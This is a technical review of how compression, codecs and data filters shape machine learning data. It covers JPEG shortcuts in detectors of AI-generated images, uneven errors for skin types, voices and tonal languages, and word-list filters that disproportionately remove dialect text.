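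The megabyte in the title does not count what the receiver already has. If the pictures in ImageNet-21K are about as large as those in ImageNet, the collection takes up about 1.6 TB, around ten million times the size of the message. The student network also starts from pretrained weights. The message mainly identifies which of the receiver's pictures show which bird, so the method works only if the receiver has suitable pictures. With the smaller ImageNet as the shared collection, 1 percent of the labels gave 22.9 percent accuracy on birds instead of 82.5 percent.

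Medical pictures have few counterparts in either collection. On blood cells, the student reached 18.2 percent accuracy, compared with the teacher's 99.1 percent. Choosing the pictures with the highest energy instead raised the student's accuracy to 59.3 percent, perhaps because pictures with unusual textures resemble cells more than clear photographs do. On colon tissue, the same change raised the student's accuracy from 18.7 to 43.5 percent, while the teacher scored 99.9 percent.

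A receiver that needs only one model may not need a data set at all. Shoshani and colleagues also tried sending just the final layer for a pretrained network that the receiver already had. On the bird task, this was quite accurate and the most efficient of the alternatives they tested, though their own method, sending labels, did better with a smaller message. Sending labels makes most sense when many receivers share the same large collection, use different kinds of network, and have to learn a series of new tasks.

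## When does a model learn the traces of compression?

A model learns the traces of compression when they help it predict the label. JPEG removes fine detail and leaves faint edges along its grid of 8 by 8 blocks, and both effects remain even if someone later saves the picture in a lossless format. If these traces are equally common in every class, they don't help a classifier predict the label. But suppose 95 percent of the pictures in one class are JPEGs and 95 percent in the other have never been compressed. A classifier that detects only compression will then be right 95 percent of the time. Compression is then a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training set for reasons unrelated to the task.

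A model can learn the traces of compression whenever the classes come from different sources, for example if one hospital supplies most of the scans that show a disease and another supplies most of the healthy ones. The best-studied case is software that tells photographs from AI-generated pictures. Researchers usually get photographs as JPEGs and save generated pictures as lossless PNGs. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) noted that this difference can make detection much easier. Such detectors are especially vulnerable because, unlike a program that can recognize cows by their shape, they rely on faint patterns in the pixels, and compression creates and destroys patterns of the same kind.

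Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, produced the shortcut deliberately. They trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 matching pictures from the generator FLUX, and changed only the compression. They then compressed test pictures to various levels and measured the average change in the probability, from 0 to 1, that each detector gave for a picture being generated:

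| Compression in training | Change for photographs | Change for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only photographs, at quality 80 | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only generated pictures, at quality 80 | +0.62 | +0.25 |

When only one class had been compressed in training, compressing any test picture pushed the detector's answer toward that class.

### The GenImage experiments

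GenImage is a large collection for training and testing detectors of generated images. Its photographs come from ImageNet and are JPEGs, most of them at quality 96. Its generated pictures come from eight generators and are uncompressed. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) found the same split between JPEG photographs and PNG generated pictures in most of the six collections it examined. In one collection both classes were PNGs, but most of the photographs had previously been JPEGs.

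To find out whether detectors used this difference, they trained a ResNet-50 on the pictures from each generator and then compressed the test pictures. At quality 95, where people can hardly tell a compressed picture from the original, the average accuracy was 53.9 percent, not much better than guessing. The detectors classified generated pictures as real, while their classifications of photographs hardly changed.

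This result may have occurred because the detectors associated compression with real photographs, or because compression erased the evidence that a picture was generated. The second explanation is quite plausible, since *CO-SPY* (2025) shows that JPEG greatly reduces the differences in fine detail between real and generated pictures.

Grommelt and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only real photographs, 1024 by 1024 pixel faces from the FFHQ collection, stored as PNGs. A real photograph contains no evidence of generation to erase. If compressing it makes a detector more likely to call it real, the detector must be responding to the effects of compression. The detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney gave these results:

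| Version of the photographs | Correctly called real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

This is strong evidence of a shortcut, although it can't show whether the detector responded to the block edges, the missing detail or both.

Other detectors may have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) compares detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector DIRE scored above 0.99 when the real pictures came from any of three JPEG collections, but only 0.40 and 0.46 when they came from two uncompressed collections. But compression can't be the whole explanation, because DIRE also scored only 0.53 with a fourth JPEG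 collection.

### Picture size as a second shortcut

The generated pictures and the photographs in GenImage also differ in size. Each generator produces squares of a fixed size, from 128 by 128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024 by 1024 for Midjourney, while the photographs vary and are often around 450 pixels on a side. The detectors resize everything to 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size, so a picture shrunk from 450 pixels has different traces from one shrunk from 256.

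Grommelt and colleagues tested the detectors on photographs of many sizes. They used versions trained without the compression difference, because the original detectors recognized nearly all JPEG photographs at any size. The retrained detectors made the most errors on photographs similar in size to the generated pictures in their training data. The BigGAN detector recognized most photographs but did badly on very small ones, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones.

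They removed the compression difference by selecting photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and compressing the generated pictures to the same quality. Detectors trained on this data were more accurate on compressed test pictures. Their average accuracy rose from 53.9 to 67.2 percent at quality 95, and from 50.6 to 55.1 percent at quality 60. The small gain at quality 60 suggests that strong compression erases much of the real evidence.

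To also remove the size difference, they used three generators that produce 512 by 512 pictures, selected photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels, and balanced the subjects of the pictures. This cut the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000, yet the average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent. With Swin-T, a small transformer, it rose from 74.1 to 85.8 percent. These averages appear to include the generator each detector was trained on, which the original detectors already recognized almost perfectly, so the gain on unseen generators was probably somewhat larger.

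Detectors trained on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion, however, lost about 7 points of accuracy on pictures of the same size from Wukong, another generator. The matching size had apparently made the original detectors look better at recognizing a new generator's pictures than they were.

### Generators that imitate JPEG

Generated pictures can contain JPEG patterns even if nobody has compressed them. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues looked for such patterns by subtracting a denoised copy from each picture, which leaves mostly noise. They then measured how closely the noise matched a shifted copy of itself, averaged over 1,000 pictures. Noise that repeats every eight pixels is typical of JPEG.

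Corvi and colleagues examined two diffusion models, ADM and Latent Diffusion, each trained separately on LSUN Bedroom and ImageNet. The photographs in LSUN Bedroom are all JPEGs of quality 75, and both models produced pictures with a clear 8 by 8 pattern when trained on them. The versions trained on ImageNet, where the pattern is barely visible, didn't. The researchers conclude that the models trained on LSUN Bedroom had learned to reproduce its compression artifacts.

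ADM provides particularly good evidence because it generates pixels directly. A latent model's decoder can leave a repeating pattern of its own, and Corvi and colleagues found an eight-pixel pattern in a model whose decoder enlarges the latents eightfold. The comparison also suggests that a generator is more likely to imitate compression when the traces are strong and the same in every picture, as in LSUN Bedroom, than when they are weaker and more varied, as in ImageNet.

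This may help explain why removing the compression difference from GenImage slightly improved detectors' accuracy on generators they had not been trained on. The difference is the same for all eight generators, so relying on it should have helped detectors recognize new ones. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that the original detectors had learned to distinguish real JPEG artifacts from one generator's imitation of them, and that other generators imitate them differently. Another possibility is that removing the difference made the detectors learn more general signs of generation. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

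### When compression seems to help

A difference in format between real and generated pictures can distort a test even if the detector was never trained to tell them apart. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested several such detectors on 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage, 100 from each of seven generators. One detector passes each picture through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion and measures how much the picture changes, because generated pictures tend to change less. It measures the change with another network, and Zhou and Wang tried both AlexNet and VGG-16.

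With AlexNet, and with pictures resized to 512 pixels, detection appeared to improve as compression increased. Zhou and Wang suspected that the photographs were less affected because they were already JPEGs. They repeated the test after saving every picture as a JPEG of quality 95, and got these AUROC values:

| Starting files | No further compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
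| Original formats | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| All saved at quality 95 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

The improvement fell by half, from 0.022 to 0.011. Most of the remaining improvement came from BigGAN images, for which the AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.979. These images are very small and have to be enlarged for the test, so compression may affect them unusually.

The apparent benefit was small and depended on the setup. With VGG-16, or without the resizing, compression made detection worse, as one would expect. Replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 raised the AUROC on the original files by 0.085, far more than the format difference changed it. The audit is therefore better evidence that format can distort a measured trend than that format greatly inflates a detector's overall score.

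### The same format can hide different histories

Two JPEGs can have very different rounding steps. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated faces, all JPEGs. They later checked 250 files from each class and found that the real faces all shared one table of rounding steps and the generated faces all shared another. The steps added up to 1,483 for the real faces and 375 for the generated ones. A program could sort these 500 files perfectly using only their headers.

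The best detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces, but no detector did reliably better than chance on a set of 80 screenshots. The screenshots lacked the difference in JPEG tables, but they also showed different subjects and came from different generators. Singh and colleagues note that they would need to re-encode both sets of faces identically and test again to learn how much compression contributed.

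Even pictures with almost identical content can differ in fine detail. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, passed photographs through the encoders and decoders of image generators. The reconstructions looked the same as the originals but contained more high-frequency detail, probably because JPEG compression had removed some of this detail from the photographs and the decoder had added plausible replacements. SAFE, a detector that relies on fine detail, identified 93 percent of the reconstructions as generated. Its detection rate fell sharply when Chen and colleagues removed only the highest frequencies.

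Saving both versions at the same high JPEG quality probably wouldn't remove this difference, because most of the decoder's extra detail would remain. Chen and colleagues instead copied the high-frequency coefficients from each photograph into its reconstruction, then blended in some of the photograph's pixels. They trained one detector on plain reconstructions and another on these closer matches. On a version of GenImage whose generated pictures were all saved at JPEG quality 96, the first was 86.2 percent accurate and the second 95.5 percent. SAFE scored 50.3 percent. The improvement suggests that the difference in fine detail had made the first detector less accurate, though part of it could come from harder training examples.

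### Checking for compression shortcuts

The simplest check is to try to predict the labels from file size, image dimensions and JPEG tables alone. If that works, the images in different classes were processed differently, and a model could learn the traces this left in the pixels.

Developers can save real and generated data in the same format. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) describes saving every picture through the same program with identical rounding tables. For video, *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) converts all clips to H.264. Re-saving makes the last compression step identical but can't restore detail lost earlier. If the photographs were already JPEGs, they are also compressed twice and the generated pictures only once. Grommelt and colleagues avoided this extra save in their training data by choosing photographs that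 already had the right JPEG quality.

Recompressing every training picture at a random quality makes the final quality a poor predictor of the label. This worked well for Ricker and colleagues, whose pictures in both classes started out uncompressed. When the originals are a mixture of JPEGs and PNGs, it reduces the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because compressing a picture twice leaves different errors from compressing it once.

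A developer can test the finished model on copies of the same pictures that differ only in compression. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) tests a detector trained only on PNGs this way, with copies saved as PNGs and as JPEGs at qualities 95 and 75. The detector's performance stayed high on all three. In contrast, *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports that saving generated PNGs as JPEGs at quality 96 substantially reduced the accuracy of most detectors it tested.

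A detector of generated images can learn to use compression as a shortcut without its accuracy revealing this. Ricker and colleagues found that one published detector, AIDE, became more accurate on one test set as compression increased, even though its scores for both real and generated pictures drifted toward "real". They recommend checking which way the scores move. If compression only erases evidence, the scores for the two classes should move toward each other. If both move in the same direction, the detector is treating compression as a sign of one class.

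Compressing the two classes by different amounts also helps reveal these shortcuts. When Ricker and colleagues compressed photographs and generated pictures equally, the two detectors with opposite shortcuts had similar accuracy. The shortcuts became obvious when the researchers tested combinations such as lightly compressed photographs with heavily compressed generated pictures.

These tests can find only the differences that a developer thinks to vary. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, argue that detectors still learn unknown shortcuts after developers suppress the known ones. They point to a detector whose training error fell steeply within about 100 steps. Such a fast drop is a reason to look for an easy clue in the data, but it is weak evidence of a shortcut, because genuine signs of a familiar generator can also be easy to learn.

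## Why does compression alter some faces and voices more than others?

When a codec has too few values to represent everyone accurately and is trained to minimize the average error, it will often represent people in small groups badly, because their errors hardly affect the average. Group size is only part of the explanation, since compression can also affect two equally large groups very differently.

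### Two values for three positions

Suppose every item in a data set is a single number and a codebook can hold only two values. Half of the majority items are at 2 and half are at 4, while all the minority items are at 7. Two of the three positions have to share a value, and the best shared value is the average of the items that use it.

Let m be the minority's share of the data. One option is to store 3 and 7. Every majority item is then off by 1, so the average squared error is 1 − m. The other option is to store 2 and a compromise between 4 and 7,

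v = (4 + 10m) / (1 + m),

which gives an average squared error of 9m(1 − m)/(1 + m). The compromise is better when 9m/(1 + m) is less than 1, that is, when m is below 1/8, or 12.5 percent. With a 10 percent minority, the errors are:

| Stored values | Majority's squared error | Minority's squared error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4.55 | 0.15 | 6.02 | 0.74 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

A codec that minimizes the average error therefore turns every 7 into 4.55, which is much closer to the majority's 4 than to the true value. The minority's error is about 40 times the majority's, although the fairer codebook would raise the average error by only 22 percent. A third value in the codebook would remove the error completely, so this kind of unfairness should be worst at low bit rates.

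Above 12.5 percent, the minority gets its own value in the codebook, and all the error is in the majority. The same pattern holds when the two groups are equally large, with the codebook storing 3 and 7 and only the more varied group having any error.

### Equal numbers, unequal error

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an old, simple form of lossy compression that scientists often apply before any other analysis. It describes each item by its position along a few directions, chosen to minimize the average squared error. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, applied it to a collection of face photographs of 1,764 pixels each. The error was higher for women's faces than for men's, and with 20 directions the gap reached about 10 percent of the total error. The gap remained when they sampled men and women with equal probability.

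For example, suppose group A varies only in its first measurement, with a variance of 4, and an equally large group B varies only in its second, with a variance of 3. If PCA can keep just one direction, it keeps the first measurement. Group A then has no error, while group B has an error of 3 and loses everything that distinguishes its members. One direction in between would give each group an error of about 1.71, but PCA minimizes the average error, which would rise from 1.5 to 1.71.

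Equalizing the raw errors isn't always sensible, because some groups are harder to compress than others whichever directions are used. Samadi and colleagues therefore define a group's loss as its average error with the shared directions, minus the lowest average error it could have had with the same number of directions chosen for that group alone. Their method, fair PCA, minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, and they prove that the losses are equal at the optimum. Their algorithm may need one extra direction to match the best possible result for two groups, or k − 1 extra for k groups. On the face photographs, ordinary PCA gave women a much higher loss than men, and fair PCA lowered women's loss and raised men's.

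Reducing the worst-off group's loss can require only a very small increase in the average error. In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) minimize the average error plus λ times the largest loss of any group. Ordinary PCA already minimizes the average error, so a small step away from its direction barely raises that error, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley gains little height. The same step usually lowers the worst-off group's loss in proportion to the size of the step. There are exceptions, such as the example with groups A and B, where the penalty has no effect until λ reaches 1/6 and the best direction then jumps straight to the even compromise.

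The study tested the method on the daily movements of 6,055 people who had worn activity monitors on their wrists. It gave four age groups equal weight and kept two directions. Ordinary PCA usually produced the largest loss for children and teenagers. With λ at 0.1, the largest group loss on new data fell by a median of 18.5 percent, while the average error rose by 0.053 percent. The youngest group's median loss fell from 291 to 237, but the losses of all three adult groups rose, including an increase from 85 to 108 for people aged 40 to 64. The study measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show whether this trade-off is worthwhile for a particular use of the compressed data.

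### Face recognition on heavily compressed JPEGs

JPEG uses the same rounding steps for every face, but faces differ in color, contrast and fine detail, so the rounding can remove more of what distinguishes some people from others. A shortage of examples can't bias the format itself, because JPEG has no training set.

Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, measured the effect on networks that judge whether two photographs show the same person. They grouped the test faces by visible traits, such as skin type and nose shape, because racial labels are a crude guide to what a face looks like. Each of the 21 trait categories had 3,000 matching pairs and 3,000 non-matching pairs, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. One set of results comes from a network trained on the original photographs, and the other from networks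 trained on photographs compressed to the same quality as the test pictures. The spread is the standard deviation across the 21 categories:

| Quality of test pictures | Accuracy, original training | Spread | Accuracy, compressed training | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.76% | 1.31 | – | – |
| 95 | 94.74% | 1.31 | 94.64% | 1.27 |
| 15 | 87.31% | 2.76 | 90.64% | 2.18 |
| 10 | 82.20% | 3.58 | 87.88% | 2.61 |
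| 5 | 66.47% | 3.85 | 80.40% | 3.81 |

At quality 95 there was no noticeable effect. At quality 5, training on compressed pictures raised the mean accuracy by almost 14 points but left the spread nearly unchanged. At qualities 10 and 15 it reduced the spread as well.

The skin types, which run from 1 for the lightest to 6 for the darkest, help explain the result at quality 5:

| Skin type | Original pictures | Quality 5, original training | Quality 5, compressed training |
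|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.86% | 72.43% | 79.57% |
| 2 | 96.33% | 68.45% | 85.93% |
| 3 | 93.98% | 67.05% | 79.93% |
| 4 | 94.07% | 67.28% | 79.23% |
| 5 | 94.85% | 60.32% | 76.97% |
| 6 | 94.82% | 61.75% | 77.72% |

The network recognized skin types 5 and 6 slightly better than types 3 and 4 on the original pictures. When it was trained on original pictures, compression lowered accuracy by about 35 points for type 5, leaving it close to chance, and by about 28 points for type 2. Training on compressed pictures brought types 5 and 6 to within three points of types 3 and 4, but accuracy for type 2 was then well above the rest, so the overall spread hardly changed. The evidence for other traits is less clear. Yucer and colleagues also list monolid eyes among the traits that suffer most, but with training on original pictures, accuracy fell by 30.1 points for monolid eyes and 29.1 for other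 eyes.

They suggested two causes, the loss of color resolution and the rounding of fine detail, but tested only the first. At quality 5, they compared ordinary JPEGs, which use chroma subsampling, with JPEGs that keep color at full resolution. Full color lowered the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the network accepts as the same person, in every category. The spread in that rate across categories fell from 3.91 to 3.28 for a network trained on original pictures from a racially imbalanced collection, and from 0.91 to 0.81 for one trained on compressed pictures from a balanced collection. The loss of color resolution therefore contributes to the unevenness, but most of the unevenness has another cause. The full-color files contain four times as many color values before rounding, so the comparison doesn't show whether using the same extra bits for brightness would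 have helped more.

Yucer and colleagues left the rounding of fine detail for future work. It could plausibly matter a great deal at quality 5, where common JPEG software makes the rounding steps ten times as large as the standard's example values. This rounds the average brightness of each 8 by 8 pixel block to a multiple of 20 levels. A face that covers a range of 120 levels in a photograph then has about six steps to describe its shape, while one that covers 40 levels, as a dark face in a poorly exposed picture might, has only two.

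Balancing the training set didn't solve the problem under heavy compression. At JPEG quality 5, the false match rate for pairs involving skin type 5 rose by an average of about 16 points with the imbalanced training set and 18 with the balanced one. But at quality 75, balancing the set improved accuracy and spread more than training on compressed images or using full color did. For pictures of ordinary quality, the choice of people in the training set probably matters more than the JPEG settings.

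### Neural codecs that lighten skin

A neural codec does learn from examples, so it can make the same kind of error as the two-value codebook. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine neural codecs on 64-by-64-pixel images of faces. More than 70 percent of the faces in the main training set, CelebA, are white. At the lowest bit rates, decoded faces of people labeled African became visibly lighter, while those of people labeled Asian, Caucasian or Indian changed less.

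PSNR and SSIM were nearly the same for all four groups. Scattered errors in one group and a consistent shift toward lighter skin in another can give the same PSNR, which depends only on the size of the errors. To detect such shifts, Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize skin type, eye type and other traits in original photographs and applied them to the decoded ones. As the bit rate fell, skin-type accuracy dropped sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the other groups. Eye-type accuracy fell most for Asian faces.

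The design of the codec affected which traits it changed. Codecs based on diffusion models had the largest gap between groups in skin type and the smallest in eye type. The reverse was true of HiFiC, a codec trained with a second network that is trained to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones. A developer who checked only skin type could easily choose the codec with the largest gap in eye type.

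A classifier can also make mistakes on blurred pictures. When Qiu and colleagues blurred original photographs without compressing them, the skin-type classifier assigned more than 30 percent of the African faces to a lighter type that is rare in that group. The corresponding share for the other groups was no more than 6 percent. So some of the apparent lightening was measurement error. But when people labeled both original and decoded faces, their accuracy on the skin type of African faces also fell, by 32 percent at about 0.02 bits per pixel. This was a large drop, though smaller than the classifier's. The human labels are better evidence that the codec changed the faces.

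Racially balanced training sets gave mixed results. Training on FaceARG reduced the gap for some codecs at intermediate bit rates, but not at rates below about 0.1 bits per pixel. Training on FairFace didn't reduce it and sometimes made it worse, perhaps because its faces appear in more varied poses. A codec trained only on African faces still lightened some of them. Qiu and colleagues think this is because skin types are unevenly represented within the group. In a similar collection, 58 percent of African faces have skin type 5 and 39 percent have type 6.

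They then trained a codec only on faces with skin type 6, and it reproduced that skin type much more accurately. This supports the training-data explanation, because the same architecture preserved dark skin better when trained on it. Training a separate codec for each group isn't a practical remedy, since few collections have skin-type labels and a codec for each combination of traits would have few examples to learn from. Samadi and colleagues also avoid compressing each group separately because doing so raises legal and ethical concerns.

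### Women's voices on the telephone

The telephone network discards everything above about 3,400 Hz, whoever is speaking. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio*, passed English recordings of 630 speakers through several codecs. They used ViSQOL, a program that predicts how good a decoded recording will sound compared with the original. Predicted quality was lower for women with every codec. The gaps below are differences between the average scores for men and women, divided by the standard deviation:

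| Codec | Bit rate (kbps) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| G.711, the usual telephone codec (two versions) | 64 | 1.18 and 1.24 |
| G.729A, a low-rate telephone codec | 8 | 1.06 |
| Opus, common in internet calls | 8 | 0.87 |
| Opus | 24 | 0.23 |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 3 | 0.08 |
| EnCodec | 24 | 0.37 |

With the telephone codecs, at least three quarters of the women's recordings scored lower than three quarters of the men's. Age, dialect region and race made little or no difference. The communications company Infobip handled over 4 billion calls with one of these codecs, G.711, in the second half of 2024, so a speech model trained on call recordings would learn from audio compressed this way.

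Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that the telephone codecs follow rules suited to male speech, but they didn't test this. It seems doubtful for G.711, which has no model of the voice and just rounds each sample. A shortage of bits can't be the cause either, because G.711 has the highest bit rate in the table and the largest gap. The narrow frequency band is a more likely cause, since women's voices tend to have more of their distinguishing energy at high frequencies. Opus, which can carry a wider band at higher bit rates, also has a much smaller gap at 24 kbps than at 8. Filtering the recordings to the telephone band without encoding them would be an easy test.

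Human listeners may also be biased. The case report *women, be aware that your vocal charisma can dwindle in remote meetings* offers two explanations for its findings about compressed speech: codecs may degrade female speech more, or listeners may be less forgiving when a woman's voice is degraded. ViSQOL applies the same calculation to every speaker, so its scores lend some support to the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

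EnCodec's scores differed little between men and women, but they varied more between languages than the other codecs' scores did. In a separate collection of about 170,000 recordings, EnCodec scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on Romance languages than on Germanic ones. At the higher bit rates, the difference between Spanish and Dutch was around 10 percent. The cause may be too little variety in EnCodec's training data, but the study didn't retrain the codec to test this.

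### Sex survives with fewer codebooks than age or accent

Many neural speech codecs use residual vector quantization, so a developer can save bits by dropping the later codebooks. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics* (October 2026), Lee, Feng and colleagues examined how this affects different traits in 17 codecs. They decoded each recording from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on. They then ran classifiers for the speaker's sex, age group, accent and other traits on each version and measured how often the results matched those for the original, after correcting for chance.

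They define a trait's depth as the point at which this agreement first reaches 90 percent of its value with all the codebooks:

depth = (k − 1)/(K − 1),

where k is the number of codebooks needed and K is the total. If a codec with eight codebooks reaches that level with the fourth, the depth is 3/7, or 43 percent. On average, sex needed the fewest codebooks, accent more, and age group and voice quality the most. A reconstruction from the early codebooks may therefore still sound clearly male or female after much of the evidence of the speaker's age has gone.

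Less common accents, such as Irish and South African English, needed more codebooks than widely represented ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the codecs' training data contains fewer examples of these accents, which would fit the two-value codebook. Age fits this explanation less well, because people between 30 and 60 probably supply most of the training speech but needed slightly more codebooks than younger or older speakers.

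Depth is measured relative to each codec's own result with all its codebooks, so a codec that preserves accents badly even with all of them can reach 90 percent of that poor result with only a few and appear to do well. Classifiers made the judgments, and they may react to distortion that people would ignore. Most of the speech was English.

### Accent in speech tokens

For speech tokens, which features are quantized can matter more than the size of the codebook. In *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (January 2026), Zhong, Wang and colleagues tested tokens from HuBERT, whose 24 layers contain different mixtures of information. They gave a decoder tokens from one speaker, for example a Scottish one, and had it generate speech in the voice of someone from southern England. If the result still sounded Scottish, the tokens must have carried the accent.

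Tokens from layers 6 and 9 preserved accent best. Many speech generators use later layers, such as layer 18, which have lost much of the accent information. Training for speech recognition removed more of it, which makes sense because a transcript is the same in any accent. With 8,192 codebook entries, the accent similarity between the source and the converted speech was 0.954 for layer 9 and 0.892 for layer 18. Reducing layer 18's codebook to 32 entries lowered the similarity to 0.814, but also raised the share of words that a recognizer got wrong from 4.3 to 8.2 percent. The small codebook therefore degraded both the words and the accent in these tests, although some developers use one to separate the two.

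Listeners rated how similar the accent in the converted speech was to the source accent on a five-point scale. For Scottish speakers, the ratings were 3.59 with layer 9 and 3.16 with layer 18. For speakers from the American Midwest, they were 3.61 and 2.39. The drop was largest for the American speakers even though the codebook had been trained on speech with accents close to American English, so rarity in the codebook's training data can't explain every lost accent. However, the converted speech sounded less like the target speaker with layer 9.

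Zhong and colleagues suggest that speech generators may drift toward mainstream accents because the tokens they use no longer specify the speaker's accent. A generator would then have to fill in an accent based on its training data. This explanation is plausible, but Zhong and colleagues didn't train a full speech generator to test it.

### When pitch changes the word

When compression removes pitch information, English speech loses some intonation, but Mandarin speech can also lose distinctions between words. For example, "ma" can mean "mother" or "horse" depending on its pitch. An estimated 60 to 70 percent of the world's languages use tone in this way, according to *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024). A codec that treats pitch the same way in every language can therefore do far more damage in some languages than in others.

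Osakuade and King (2026), in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, tested Mandarin and Yorùbá, a West African language. They trained simple classifiers to identify vowels and their tones, first from the continuous features of HuBERT-type models and then from quantized versions of those features. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Features | Mandarin vowels | Mandarin tones | Yorùbá vowels | Yorùbá tones |
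|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| One codebook, 500 entries | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Two stages, 50 + 450 entries | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The models were trained on Mandarin and on African languages, so the continuous features contained the tones. Quantization removed much of that information while leaving the vowels almost intact. Osakuade and King attribute this to tone changing the features much less than the choice of vowel does. To keep the total squared error low, a codebook uses most of its entries to distinguish speech sounds, so sounds with different tones end up sharing an entry even when no group is rare.

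The two-stage method is a form of residual quantization. Its first codebook holds 50 typical speech sounds, leaving a remainder in which tone is more prominent. The two codebooks together have as many entries as the single codebook, but choosing one entry from each can take 14.5 bits instead of 9, so some of the gain may come from using more bits. In Mandarin, a single codebook with 5,000 entries did even better, scoring 0.87 for tones with 12.3 bits. The main advantage of two stages is that a language model has far fewer different tokens to learn. Osakuade and King tested only the features, so it remains unknown how many words a speech model would confuse.

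### Few tests of models trained on the compressed data

Yucer and colleagues come closest to showing how uneven compression affects a model trained on the compressed data, but their networks perform one narrow task and the clear differences between groups appear at extreme settings. Most photographs in ImageNet have a JPEG quality of about 96, and Yucer and colleagues found no effect at that quality. Qiu and colleagues' lowest rate, 0.02 bits per pixel, leaves about 10 bytes for an entire face. The latents of SD-XL and FLUX.1 take up 1 and 4 bits per pixel if each number is stored in 16 bits, which is 50 and 200 times that rate.

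Milder compression could still matter for small faces, which SD-XL's encoder alters badly, but TokBench averages its face scores over everyone, so they don't show differences between groups. A direct test would be to train one copy of an image generator on original pictures and another on the same pictures compressed at rates developers use, then have people judge both copies' portraits of people with different skin types. The equivalent for speech would be to train one model on full recordings and another on the same recordings limited to the telephone band, then compare their errors for women and men. Few studies have run tests like these on a general-purpose model. If the lightening in Qiu and colleagues' pictures also occurs at ordinary bit rates, a larger training set won't average it out, because the errors all go in the same direction.

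## How do filters and labels decide which groups a model can represent?

A codec makes a person's picture or voice less accurate, whereas a filter can remove it from the training set entirely. A filter that removes more of one group's items than another's changes the proportions of the data, even if none of its rules mentions either group. Let p be a group's share of the items before filtering, k the fraction of its items that the filter keeps, and m the fraction it keeps of everything else. The group's share afterwards is

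p′ = pk / (pk + (1 − p)m).

Suppose a group wrote 10 percent of the pages, and a filter keeps 60 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. The group's share falls to 6.9 percent. The size of this shift depends on k/m, the fraction of the group's pages kept divided by the fraction of other pages kept, and not on how many pages the filter removes overall. When a pipeline applies several filters, these ratios multiply, so three filters with these rates would cut the share from 10 percent to 3.2 percent.

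### A list of forbidden words

The developers of C4 dropped every page that contained any word from a list originally made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the list. They couldn't know who had written each page, so they used a program trained on tweets and census data to estimate which group's English each page most resembled. The list removed 42 percent of the pages closest to African American English and 32 percent of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those closest to white-aligned English. Much of the removed text wasn't obscene. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent fell into clusters that were largely sexual, and other clusters were about medicine, law or politics.

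In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same program to 12 text collections. In C4, the share of pages closest to African American English was 0.11 percent without the word list and 0.07 percent with it, as the formula predicts from the 42 percent removal rate. The list therefore made these pages rarer, but it did not cause most of their scarcity.

These counts are rough. Three native speakers of African American English checked a sample of the C4 pages and found recognizable features of the dialect in only 23 percent of those the program had rated at least 90 percent likely to be in it. Many of the pages were lists of search terms and artists' names. The 42 percent figure may therefore partly reflect how the word list affects pages about hip-hop.

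*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested the same word list and three other filters on recent Common Crawl text. The study examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. Within this set, the word list had flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It had flagged 61.4 percent of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men. A list of slurs differed slightly in the other direction, flagging 3.5 percent of transgender mentions and 5.7 percent of cisgender ones.

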